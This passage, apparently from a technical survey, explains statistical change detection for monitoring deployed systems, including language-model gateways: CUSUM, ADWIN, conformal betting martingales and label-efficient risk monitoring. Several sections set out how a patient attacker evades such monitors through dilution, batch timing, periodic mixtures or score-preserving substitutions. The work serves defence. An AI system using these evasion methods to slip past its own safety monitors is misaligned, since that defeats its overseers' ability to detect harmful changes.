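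The rule limits how often false alarms occur. Betting methods can instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that the expected delay must then grow at least logarithmically with the time of the change.

### Batches of 10, 50, 100 and 1,000

Many systems test one batch at a time, as a Shewhart chart does. Suppose again that the scores have unit variance, that their mean rises from 0 to 0.5, and that the average run length has to be 10,000 items. The detector flags a batch if the batch's mean score is too high. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019) states that the average run length of such a test, counted in batches, is 1/p, where p is the probability of a false alarm per batch. A detector with batches of B items can therefore set p to B/10,000.

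The mean of B scores has a standard deviation of 1/√B, so the change moves it by 0.5√B of its own standard deviations. For B = 50, p is 0.005, which puts the threshold at 2.58 standard deviations. The change moves the batch mean by 3.54 standard deviations, so a batch made up entirely of post-change items has an 83 percent chance of raising an alarm. An alarm therefore takes an average of 1/0.83 = 1.2 such batches, or 60 items. The table gives the same calculation for four batch sizes. Its last column assumes the change is equally likely to begin at any position within a batch.

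| Batch size | False-alarm probability per batch | Probability that a full post-change batch raises an alarm | Expected delay, change at batch boundary | Expected delay, change at random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 6.6% | 152 items | 155 items |
| 50 | 0.005 | 83% | 60 items | 67 items |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99.6% | 100 items | 97 items |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | nearly 100% | 1,000 items | 580 items |

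Small batches contain too little evidence, and testing items one at a time would take more than 1,500 items on average to detect the shift. Large batches contain more than enough evidence, but the detector has to wait for them to fill. The best size for this shift is about 40 items, which gives a delay of 58 items, compared with 49 for CUSUM. The best size would be larger for a smaller shift, so an operator who does not know the size of the next attack cannot choose it in advance.

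If an attack starts mid-batch, the first batch mixes clean and hostile items, which can help or hurt the detector. With batches of 1,000, the worst case is an attack that starts at a batch boundary. A later start leaves less time before the next test, and 200 hostile items at the end of a batch are enough to raise an alarm with a probability of 97 percent. With batches of 100, the worst start is about 23 items before the end of a batch. That batch is then likely to raise no alarm, and the expected delay rises to 111 items. An attacker gains more from good timing when the attack is short. A detector with batches of 50 catches a 50-item attack with a probability of 83 percent if the attack fills one batch, but only 38 percent if it is split equally between two.

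Testing each batch separately delays detection mainly because it discards the evidence from earlier batches. Suppose the gateway receives its scores in batches of 10 and an attack starts at a batch boundary. A CUSUM of the batch totals takes about five batches, or 50 items, to detect the attack. Testing each batch separately takes three times as long on the same data.

Shewhart's chart is optimal in a different sense. Among detectors with the same false-alarm rate, it has the highest probability of raising the alarm at the moment of the change. It suits a single large deviation, such as one 40-kilobyte exploit, that does its damage before a second item arrives.

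Batches have another advantage when the detector avoids assuming a distribution by using only the ranks of the scores. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* shows that a single item can exceed the usual limits of three standard deviations only if there are at least 370 earlier items to rank it against, and with exactly 370 it must be the largest or smallest of the 371. A batch of three can exceed the limits with only 12 earlier items.

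### Dilution

So far, every item after the change has come from the new distribution, but at a busy gateway hostile requests are usually mixed with ordinary ones. If a fraction e of the items is hostile and each hostile item raises the expected score by δ, the overall mean rises by only eδ. A batch test then needs 1/e² times as many items for the same error probabilities. If one item in ten is hostile, a test that would need 50 items if all were hostile needs 5,000.

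CUSUM's delay follows the same rule if the average run length grows in proportion. With one item in ten hostile and a run length of one million, its delay is about 4,900 items, 100 times as long as before. If the run length stays at 10,000, the delay is only about 1,500 items, but there is a false alarm every 10,000 items on average, which is often for such a weak signal.

*Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics* (2025) finds the same limit for tests that compare whole distributions rather than means. With a reference sample of m items, the test can detect contamination only if the contaminated share exceeds the order of 1/√m. A patient attacker can stay below any such limit by sending fewer requests per hour.

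The 1/e² rule assumes that hostile items do not stand out individually. Suppose one request in a thousand is hostile but scores five standard deviations above normal. The overall mean moves by 0.005, and a CUSUM tuned to that shift with a run length of one million would take almost 150,000 requests to detect the change. A CUSUM that uses the likelihood ratio of the mixture, 1 − e + eL(x), gains more than five units of evidence from a typical hostile request and crosses its threshold after about three of them, or about 3,000 requests in total. Averaging the scores before testing them would lose this advantage.

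### Gradual change

Incremental drift has no full-sized shift to detect at first. Liang and colleagues extend the theory to this case by letting the post-change distribution vary with time. They define g(n) as the total divergence over the first n items after the change and prove that no detector's delay can be much shorter than the n at which

g(n) = log(average run length).

A CUSUM that knows the shape of the change achieves this delay in the limit of long run lengths. If the mean of unit-variance scores rises by v per item, the i-th item contributes (vi)²/2, and the sum is about v²n³/6. The delay for such a ramp is therefore about

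n ≈ (6 · log(average run length) / v²)^(1/3).

With v = 0.001 and a run length of 10,000, this gives a delay of 381 items, by which time the mean has risen by 0.38. A ramp ten times slower takes only 4.6 times as long to detect, about 1,770 items, and the mean has then risen by 0.18. A slow ramp gives the detector more time to accumulate evidence before the change becomes large, but someone has to specify the kind of ramp it should detect.

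For changes of this kind, the statistic no longer has a simple recursion, because a new item can make an earlier starting point more plausible. Liang and colleagues give an example in which the mean is assumed to grow exponentially and the first three observations are 1, 0 and 10. After two observations, the most plausible starting point is the second, but the 10 is so large that it fits better with growth that began at the first. The detector therefore has to keep a window of past items, and the proof requires the window to be at least as long as the detection delay. For the ramp of 0.001 per item, a window of 100 would be too short for the guarantee.

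If a change fades over time, the theorem still applies as long as the divergence per item decreases more slowly than 1/n, because the total divergence then grows fast enough. If the divergence per item decreases like 1/n, the total grows only logarithmically, and Liang and colleagues warn that detection becomes extremely poor.

These results require a reference that stays fixed at its pre-change value. An updating reference follows the ramp. A moving average that gives each new item a weight of 1/m has a memory of about m items and settles v · m behind the stream. With v = 0.00001 and m = 1,000, the gap never exceeds 0.01 standard deviations, apart from noise, even though the mean moves by 20 standard deviations in a day of two million requests. A detector with a fixed reference, tuned to the ramp and with a run length of one million, would need about 9,400 requests, or seven minutes, to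 detect the change. A CUSUM that compares scores with the moving reference and is tuned to shifts of 0.5 standard deviations would hardly react. Ignoring the reference's own noise, it would raise an alarm every 680,000 items on average instead of every million.

A detector can still recover the trend from the moving reference, because with this kind of average the sum of all gaps is exactly m times the distance the reference has moved. But a detector that keeps this sum effectively stores the reference's starting point, so it has a fixed reference.

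*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) constructs changes that a detector comparing two windows cannot find even with unlimited data. If the reference is fixed and the current window has length l, a change goes undetected when the mixture of two distributions repeats with period l and has the same average as in the reference. Suppose half of the gateway's requests come from each of two client programs, in random order, and later the programs take turns in blocks of 500. Every window of 1,000 requests still contains 500 from each. The stream has drifted, because the arrival time now predicts the program, but the two windows match under any measure of distance. A window of a different length would reveal the change.

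### ADWIN, a window that sets its own length

Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced ADWIN (adaptive windowing) in 2007 to balance the steadiness of a long window against the faster adaptation of a short one without a preset length. It works on values between 0 and 1. Each new value extends the window, and ADWIN then checks every way of splitting the window into an older part W₁ and a newer part W₂. If the means of the two parts differ by at least ε for some split, it discards the older part and checks again. In the version that Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021) analyse in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*,

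ε = √(log(1/δ) / (2|W₁|)) + √(log(1/δ) / (2|W₂|)),

where |W₁| and |W₂| are the numbers of items in the two parts and δ sets the confidence level. The original threshold combines the two lengths through their harmonic mean and, as Khan and Sadaoui (2026) describe in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, uses log(4|W|/δ), which grows with the window.

Each square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that the mean of n independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by more than √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) is at most δ. With δ = 0.001, the means of two halves of 500 items have to differ by 0.17 before ADWIN cuts the window, and those of two halves of 5,000 by 0.053.

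Hoeffding's inequality can be used without knowing the distribution, but its bound has to cover the largest variance that values between 0 and 1 can have, so it is a poor fit for rare events. When failed logins rise from 2 to 3 percent, the gap of 0.01 must exceed ε for ADWIN to detect the change. With δ = 0.001, this typically takes about 34,500 requests after the change, even with unlimited older items. The logarithmic rule gave 6,200 for a detector that is given both percentages. The false-alarm guarantees differ between the two settings, but most of the difference in delay arises because ADWIN is not given these percentages.

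Komiyama and colleagues also found a gap in the original proof. Bifet and Gavaldà had allowed for the many splits that ADWIN tests, but they treated the length of the window as fixed in advance, when it depends on the data. Komiyama and colleagues repaired the proof with a bound that holds for all possible windows at once. A stream of T items has at most T² windows, and with a probability of at least 1 − 2/T, the mean of every window W lies within √(log(T³)/(2|W|)) of its expected value. For a million items the logarithm is 41, compared with 6.9 for δ = 0.001, so the margins become about two and a half times as wide. The operator also has to know T in advance, which is impossible for an endless stream.

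With this correction, Komiyama and colleagues prove that ADWIN probably never cuts the window if the mean stays constant. If the mean jumps M times, the sum of ADWIN's estimation errors over T items is of order √(MT), apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do fundamentally better. The bound holds for jumps of any size, because a jump too small for ADWIN to detect adds little error to the estimate.

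This last property is less reassuring for someone looking for attacks. The theorem bounds the error in the estimated mean but not the time until an alarm, and an attack can do harm while barely moving the mean.

Under slow drift of b per item, the window grows to a length of order b^(−2/3), which balances two errors. The random error of a mean over W items is about 1/√W, and drift within the window adds an error of about bW. The two are equal at W = b^(−2/3). For b = 0.000001, this gives a window of 10,000 items and an error of about 0.01. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) finds the same exponent for a different task, estimating the quantiles used as thresholds.

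The constants have a large effect. Under steady drift, the means of the two parts differ by bW/2 wherever the split falls, and ε is smallest when the two parts are equal in size. With the corrected margins for a million items, the difference in means reaches ε only at about 87,000 items, rather than 10,000.

ADWIN keeps old items until it detects a difference, so unlike a moving average with a fixed memory, it eventually reacts to a slow ramp. Its delay grows as b^(−2/3), just as the ramp formula's delay grows as v^(−2/3). But each cut discards the oldest items, so after ten cuts the window covers only the latest stretch of the ramp. Unless the operator keeps a record of past cuts, they can't tell how far the stream has moved in total.

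### Known baselines and independent items

CUSUM's optimality depends on knowing f₀. *Quickest Change Detection* considers this reasonable when changes are rare and there is time to estimate the baseline. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls the assumption of a single distribution before and after the change "extremely oversimplified". Small errors in the baseline have large effects on false alarms and delay. If the gateway estimates its normal mean from 100 items, it is typically off by 0.1 standard deviations. When the true mean is 0.1 higher than the estimate, the CUSUM with a run length of 10,000 raises a false alarm every 1,500 items on average. When it is 0.1 lower, false alarms become much rarer, but the delay rises from 49 to about 73 items.

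Recent proofs relax this assumption. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* derives a lower limit on the delay when f₀ can be any member of a class of distributions, and gives a detector that reaches it asymptotically. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) shows that, for any fixed gap in the mean, the delay still grows only with the logarithm of the run length, though the constants get worse as the gap shrinks. Both papers still assume that one stable distribution generates the data until the change, whereas under concept drift the baseline moves before any attack begins.

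The assumption of independence is the other weak point, because requests arrive in sessions and sensor readings resemble the readings just before them. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the next and the correlation halves with every further step, the variance of long sums of scores is three times what it would be under independence. A CUSUM designed for 10,000 items between false alarms then raises one every few hundred items at best. Lai's theory covers dependent data by replacing each likelihood ratio with one that is conditional on all earlier items, and replacing D with the long-run average evidence per item. The operator then needs a correct model of how items depend on each other, both before and after the change.

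Without such a model, a worst-case correction can require a very wide safety margin. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers windows made up of independent blocks of up to L related items. A window of n items may then be worth only n/L independent ones, so 4,000 items in blocks of 100 may count as 40. The resulting margin was about 0.4, too wide to be useful for error rates of a few percent. In 840 test settings with bursts, the uncorrected method still kept its average false-positive rate at 4.1 percent. The bursts were much milder than the worst case, but an attacker could deliberately create worse ones.

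Language models have both problems. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes running change detectors on scores such as refusal rates or measures of safety, but notes that users adapt to earlier answers and that model updates alter the responses. A user may rephrase a refused prompt ten times, and a CUSUM that treats the attempts as independent counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence that the stream has changed.

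## What is proved about false alarms under continuous monitoring

Suppose the gateway compares each hour's scores with its reference and raises an alarm whenever a statistical test finds a difference at the 5 percent level. If nothing changes and the hours are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 percent, within a day and more than 99.9 percent within a week. A stricter level of 0.1 percent delays false alarms, but one is still almost certain within a year. CUSUM also eventually raises a false alarm on a stream that never changes, as does any detector with a finite average run length.

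Operators can tolerate recurring false alarms if each one only requires someone to look at a chart. If an alarm takes a model out of service, they may prefer a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

### Betting that something has changed

Testing by betting provides such a limit. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Before each item arrives, the gambler chooses a function b that gives a payoff factor for every possible score. The factor cannot be negative, and it must average at most 1 if nothing has changed. The wealth after item t is

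Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ · bₜ(Xₜ), with M₀ = 1.

No strategy makes money on average while the stream stays the same, so great wealth is evidence of a change. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, makes this precise:

P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

For α = 0.05 the threshold is 20. To see why the inequality holds, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. No stopping rule can make the game favourable, so the average final wealth is at most 1. If more than 5 percent of unchanged streams reached 20, those streams alone would raise the average above 1.

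For example, let p be the share of normal scores that lie below the new score. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A simple bet has the factor 1 + η(p − 0.5), where η lies between −2 and 2. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) also uses this bet. A positive η is a bet that scores have risen. With η = 2, the factor is 2p. In the table, the scores rise from the fifth item on.

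| Item | p | Factor 2p | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.42 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 1.86 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 1.90 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 3.68 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 1.78 | 6.55 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 22.7 |

The wealth passes 20 at the tenth item, the sixth after the change. With such a large bet, though, a single p of 0.01 would reduce the wealth by 98 percent. After 100 normal items the typical wealth is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, even though a few very lucky streams keep the average at 1. Practical methods bet less and learn η from earlier values of p. The guarantee holds for any such strategy as long as the gambler fixes each bet before seeing the item.

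The likelihood ratio L in CUSUM is also a valid bet. In betting terms, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds a new unit of wealth before every item, so its threshold controls only the average run length.

### Ranks in place of a known baseline

Calculating p in this way requires the distribution of normal scores, which the gateway does not know. In 2003 Vladimir Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alexander Gammerman used ranks instead. A conformal p-value gives the new score's rank among all the scores so far, including itself, as a fraction. If the new score exceeds 90 of 99 earlier ones, p is a random number between 0.90 and 0.91. (Many papers rank in the opposite direction, so that high scores have small p-values.)

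The method assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the items is equally probable. Independent items from any single distribution are exchangeable. The hundredth score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, and its rank is independent of the ranks the earlier scores had when they arrived. The p-values are therefore independent and uniform, so betting on them is a fair game, and the gambler's wealth is a conformal test martingale. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves the 1/α bound for any sequence of bets whose payoffs average at most 1 and never decrease as the item gets stranger.

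Because the martingale compares each item only with earlier ones, it cannot detect a problem present from the start. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows this for a classifier that receives harmful data from its first day. The items all come from the same distribution, so the stream is exchangeable and the martingale's wealth does not grow. When the shift came a little later and lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent, the martingale detected it in only a small fraction of 50 runs.

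### Contamination and the fixed reference

Even a change that the martingale could detect becomes harder to detect over time, because post-change items join the ranking pool. Suppose the pool holds 100 normal scores and new scores rise by one standard deviation. The first new scores have an average p of 0.76. After 100 post-change items, half the pool is post-change scores, and the average p is 0.63. After 900 it is 0.53, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.5 of an unchanged stream. If the martingale has not reached the threshold by then, it may never raise an alarm. Shaer and colleagues note that standard conformal martingales have no general guarantee of eventually detecting a change.

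Ranking every new score against a fixed reference avoids contamination but makes the betting game unfair. If the reference scores happen to average 0.1 standard deviations below the true mean, the p-values will keep averaging 0.53, and a gambler who learns to bet on high values will typically reach a capital of 20 within about 600 items, even though the data distribution has not changed.

The conditional conformal martingale that Shaer and colleagues introduced corrects for this error by taxing each bet. Its factor is

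1 + κ(η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε),

where ε is the largest error the reference is likely to have, |η|ε is the tax, and κ scales the bet so that the factor stays between 0 and 2. For n reference items, ε = √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) covers the error with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.043, so bets make money on average only if the mean of p is above 0.543 or below 0.457. This corresponds to a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations. With 100 reference items, the shift would have to be about 0.5. The total probability of a false alarm is at most α + (1 − α)δ, or just under 10 percent if both are 0.05.

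The tax delays detection of late changes, because a gambler who bets through a long quiet period keeps paying it and has to win the money back after the change. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, published in October 2026, proves that with a constant bet the expected delay can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period. Its solution is to divide the initial unit of wealth among gamblers who each hold cash until a different item arrives. Each gambler then spreads the money over all possible constant bets, and the successful bets come to dominate. Unlike the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, this adds no new money, so Ville's inequality still applies.

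The shares shrink slowly. The first gambler gets 37 percent of the wealth, and the one who starts at item 4,001 gets about 2.5 millionths. To reach the threshold alone, that later gambler has to multiply this share by about eight million, while a gambler who started with all the wealth would have to multiply it by 20. Evidence accumulates on a logarithmic scale, and the natural logarithm of the required factor rises only from 3.0 to 15.9. The delay therefore grows logarithmically with the time of the change, which is the slowest growth possible under this kind of guarantee.

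The synthetic test used 1,000 reference scores followed by a stream whose mean rose by one standard deviation, with 100 runs per setting. The earlier conditional martingale took a median of 24 items to detect a change at the start of the stream and 216 to detect one that came after 4,000 normal items. In the second case, the new method detected 90 percent of the changes within 72 items, while the earlier method needed 245.

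In a second test, a fixed image classifier processed up to 8,000 clean photographs and then heavily corrupted ones, and the monitor received the classifier's uncertainty about each one. With 1,000 reference photographs and a change after 8,000 clean ones, the median detection delay was 51 photographs for the new method and 245 for the earlier one. The false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent for every method except the standard conformal martingale, which reached 10 percent with 4,000 reference photographs and 500 or more clean photographs before the change.

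The exact algorithm requires memory that grows with the square of the number of items. A day of two million requests at the gateway would require storing on the order of four trillion numbers. In practice, the gateway would have to monitor batch averages, which would cause delays.

### Changes that the operator expects

A fixed reference also makes a monitor sensitive to harmless drift. If phone requests have higher scores than other requests and more customers start using phones, the wealth grows even though neither kind of request has changed.

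*Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) describes how to separate evidence of change within each label from evidence of change in label frequency when labels are available. One gambler ranks each item only among items with the same label, while another bets on the labels. The product of their wealths is again a valid martingale. If the first gambler has 0.8 and the second has 40, the product of 32 justifies an alarm, and nearly all the evidence comes from a change in how often each label occurs.

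*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) allows for a change in inputs by weighting the reference items. Suppose 20 of 100 reference requests came from phones, and phones now send half the traffic. Each phone request in the reference gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each other request gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted rank of a new score then measures how unusual that score is for the current mix of traffic. If only the mix has changed, the weighted p-values are still uniform.

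WATCH has to learn the weights, and it runs two monitors to do so. An ordinary conformal martingale looks only at the inputs. If it detects a change, WATCH starts to train a classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones and computes weights from its output. The main martingale uses these weights to rank prediction errors, which requires the true labels. Together the two monitors suggest a cause:

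| Input monitor | Weighted monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | A mild change in inputs that the weights explain |
| Alarm | Alarm | A change in inputs too large for the weights |
| Quiet | Alarm | A change in the relation between inputs and labels |

The diagnosis in the second row can be wrong. If a new client program changes the traffic in the same week that thieves start using the export function, both monitors may raise an alarm even though the weights could have handled the new program by itself.

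In the main test of tolerance, Prinster and colleagues predicted medical expenditure and changed the mix of people after the first 500 of 3,000 test cases, repeating the test with 200 random seeds. The prediction intervals were meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time, and after the change they did so even more often. The standard martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one stayed below its threshold while the system narrowed the intervals. On small photographs, the weighted martingale did not respond when under half of the pictures were slightly brightened. It responded to stronger brightening without raising an alarm, and raised one when 70 percent of the pictures had the most severe brightening.

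Prinster and colleagues also changed the relation between inputs and labels and compared WATCH with the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks errors directly. Both kept the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent. The average delays, in items, were:

| Data | WATCH | Error tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

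When both methods controlled only the average run length, at 20,000 items, the gap mostly disappeared, with delays of 102 against 111, 156 against 154, and 143 against 193. The methods also respond to different changes, since error tracking responds to evidence that the error rate has risen, while a martingale can grow after any change in the ranks.

The proof that weighted p-values are independent originally omitted an assumption. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while reviewing the theory with Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, and added a counterexample with three observations. The corrected theorem allows a new item to depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. Independent items satisfy this assumption, so the experiments are unaffected. The assumption fails when a user rephrases a prompt immediately after a refusal.

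### Harm instead of change

Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed tracking error because many changes are harmless. They test the hypothesis that the average error since monitoring began has never exceeded the original error by more than a set tolerance. Their method raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the current average exceeds the tolerance plus an upper confidence bound on the original error. The lower bound must hold at all times simultaneously. The drift can take any form.

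This requires labels, which are expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many labels from a model. Suppose a second language model labels 1,500 prompts, and its labels differ from those of the gateway's safety classifier on 12 percent of them. Staff label another 100 prompts. On these, the classifier's error rate is 9 percent when measured against the staff's labels and 13 percent when measured against the model's labels. The model's labels therefore overstate the error rate by 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12 − 4 = 8 percent.

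This estimate is correct on average no matter how bad the model's labels are, because the human labels measure the model's bias. Bad labels only make the estimate less precise. A weight can reduce the influence of the model's labels, but the monitor has to set it using only earlier data, as with bets.

In the language-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, as it answered questions from several public tests. Each step supplied one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200, they added questions that a larger model had failed to answer. The true average error exceeded the tolerance at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and human labels alone did so at about step 530. In a comparison of labelling models, the average alarm came at step 450 with labels from GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with labels from a small model.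 In an image test with gradually increasing noise, the error exceeded the tolerance at step 600. Alarms came at about step 760 with both kinds of labels and about step 800 with human labels alone, while a method without human labels raised no alarm.

The savings are modest, and Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a false-alarm probability of 25 percent, which makes alarms easier to raise. Averaging over the whole time the monitor has been running also slows detection. Suppose the classifier's error rate is 2 percent for 1,000 steps and then rises to 10 percent, and the tolerance is 3 percentage points. The average takes another 600 steps to reach 5 percent, and the bounds add further delay.

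The human-labelled items must also be a random sample of the stream. If the gateway's staff label only flagged requests, the correction leaves out undetected attacks. Even with random sampling, one successful attack in 100,000 requests barely changes the average error.

### Text, images and other unstructured streams

All these methods require choosing in advance which score or loss to monitor. This is difficult for text, because a stream of clinical notes, for example, can change in length, tone, structure or medical content. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns its score from the data. After each item, it estimates when a change may have begun and trains a classifier to distinguish the items before that point from those after it. The classifier then scores the next item. The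 return on the bet is this score minus the classifier's average score on a calibration set of normal items. One version has a language model propose yes/no questions about the data and uses the answers to train the classifier.

The guarantee is weaker than Ville's because it concerns only the average run length and holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows. In the experiments, 30 calibration items were enough to keep the average run length near or above its target. But this is an average over many possible calibration sets, while an operator has only one. If half of all normal notes mention medication, the share in a set of 30 will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. An unlucky set can therefore cause repeated early alarms even when the average is on target, because very long runs from lucky sets raise the average.

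The tests used three streams. In restaurant reviews, Zhou and colleagues raised the share that mention ambiance from 52 to 88 percent. In bird photographs, they raised the share with yellow bills from 17 to 64 percent, and in another version the share with white crowns from 30 to 95 percent. The third stream was clinical notes drafted by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. They ran methods that use a language model 30 times per setting and the others 100 times.

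On the reviews, the version with learned questions was the fastest except for a monitor that knew the true difference between old and new reviews, which was only slightly faster. One learned question was whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. A fixed monitor based on a written description of the shift was surprisingly slow because the description matched the actual change poorly. On the clinical notes, a classifier trained on embeddings (numerical representations of whole texts) was faster than the questions because the update had changed many features at once. The questions still helped find the cause. They showed that doctors had needed to restructure notes or remove unnecessary content less often, which matched the doctors' own reports.

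### Streams that are not exchangeable

Ville's inequality holds for any fair game, but a stream that violates the assumptions can make the game unfair. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) monitored systems that continually corrected the forecasts of fixed models for electricity use, road traffic, weather and similar data. On exchangeable synthetic data, their martingale raised a false alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On the real streams, it raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs, although the 5 percent guarantee implies an average of at most about 7 runs with alarms. Detectors that control the average run length also raised alarms in all 135. Han and Qu had not planted any corruption in the real data, but some of these alarms may have been justified because they did not assume that the data were stable.

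*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows in a controlled test that overlap alone can cause such alarms. Each score measures the error of a 96-step forecast, and a new forecast starts at every step, so consecutive scores share 95 of their 96 values. A large error stays in the score for 96 steps, so high ranks come in long streaks, and the gambler makes money by betting that they will continue. On synthetic data with no change, the overlap increased the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only every 96th score restored the guarantee when the scoring model was correct and did not learn. The gateway would have the same problem if it scored a window of 1,000 requests and moved it by 100 at a time. Non-overlapping windows would avoid this, but would give the gateway only a tenth as many scores.

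Updating a model can also hide a lasting change in the data. Han and colleagues found that the correction system adapted to such a change within 96 steps, after which its errors no longer revealed it. The errors of the original fixed model stayed high. A detector that updates should therefore keep an unchanged copy of its old model and monitor that copy's errors as well.

False alarms can also do damage if the system responds to them automatically. In one weather stream, each alarm reset part of the correction system's estimate of its own uncertainty. With two of the three forecasting models, all six runs then produced errors so large that Han and Qu had to stop the runs. Without the monitor, the same system ran through the episode without this failure.

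For streams of prompts, Xie adds that the documents and tools a language model draws on also change over time, so exchangeability is hard to justify even if users behave consistently. Daily cycles also violate exchangeability. If requests score lower at night than during the day, a conformal martingale can raise an alarm on the first evening. Ranking each request only among earlier ones from the same hour of the day removes the daily cycle, but not the effects of a holiday rush or a new client program.

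Under the theorem, an alarm caused by harmless drift is not false, because the stream has changed. If the gateway goes through 20 harmless changes for every attack and the monitor detects them all, about 95 percent of its alarms are unrelated to an attack, even though the 5 percent guarantee still holds.

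## What is proved about telling slow drift from a slow attack

Even when an alarm is justified, operators may not know whether to retrain the detector or call the security team. A detector can distinguish drift from an attack only if the two produce different data.

### When both leave the same data

Suppose request sizes at the gateway creep upward for six months, either because customers have bought phones with better cameras or because an attacker is gradually training the detector to accept large requests. Let P be the distribution of the whole observed sequence in the harmless case and Q its distribution under attack. Any alarm rule divides the possible sequences into those that raise an alarm by a given time and those that do not. If P = Q, the sequences that raise an alarm have the same total probability in both cases, so a detector that catches 90 percent of these attacks also raises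 an alarm in 90 percent of the harmless cases. More computing power, a different window or a random element in the rule does not change this, and an alarm does not make an attack any more likely to be the cause.

For control systems, Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, add a detector's probability of missing an attack to its probability of a false alarm. The sum is exactly 1 for a detector that ignores the data and guesses. No detector can achieve a lower sum if and only if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of observations with and without an attack is zero at all times. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) also gives this condition.

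If the divergence between an attack and its harmless counterpart over the whole sequence is at most log(1/(1 − ε²)), the best detector's probability of catching the attack exceeds its probability of a false alarm by at most ε. For ε = 0.1, the limit on the divergence is about 0.01. In the password-guessing campaign, which raises failed logins from 2 to 3 percent, each request adds 0.0022 to the divergence, so the total passes the limit at the fifth request. To stay below it for a million requests, the attacker could add only about 20 failed logins. This calculation assumes that the operators know the normal rate exactly. If ordinary drift could also have raised the rate to 3 percent, the campaign may have a harmless counterpart with zero divergence, and the attacker could then add many more failed logins and still stay below the limit.

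An attack that no detector can find may still do great damage. Khazraei and Pajic study machines that are unstable without their controller, as some aircraft are. They show that, under certain stability conditions, an attacker who knows the system and can falsify all its sensor readings can drive the machine arbitrarily far from its safe state while keeping the readings almost indistinguishable from normal ones.

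The argument applies only to attacks that have a harmless counterpart. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, prove that such attacks exist for stored sensor records when at least one sensor's records are unprotected. Suppose the records of two pressure gauges are identical. Both gauges may have measured the same pressure, or the second may have measured 10 percent more and an attacker scaled its records down. A detector with only the records cannot tell these cases apart, even given that an attacker altered at most one gauge's records.

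Detectors that reduce each item to a score have further blind spots. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, proves that if items are independent, these martingales cannot detect any change that leaves the distribution of the score the same. In a demonstration that used the confidence of a simple classifier trained on handwritten digits as the score, Hallberg Szabadváry replaced each digit with a handwritten letter that had nearly the same score. The martingale behaved as it had on digits, while letters chosen without regard to their scores set it off quickly. A different score could have revealed the change, because the pictures differed plainly. The ideal score is the likelihood ratio between the new and old distributions, which preserves all the divergence between them, but computing it requires knowing the attack in advance. Hallberg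 Szabadváry suggests combining several scores, each aimed at a different suspected change.

### Small shares and imperfect imitation

An attacker who sends only a small share of the traffic cannot imitate every drift. If 5 percent of requests are hostile and honest traffic stays the same, every kind of honest request keeps at least 95 percent of its former share. Suppose the old client program's share of requests falls from 80 percent to 20 percent. The attacker could not have pushed it below 76 percent alone, so customers must have caused most of the drop, though the attacker may have contributed.

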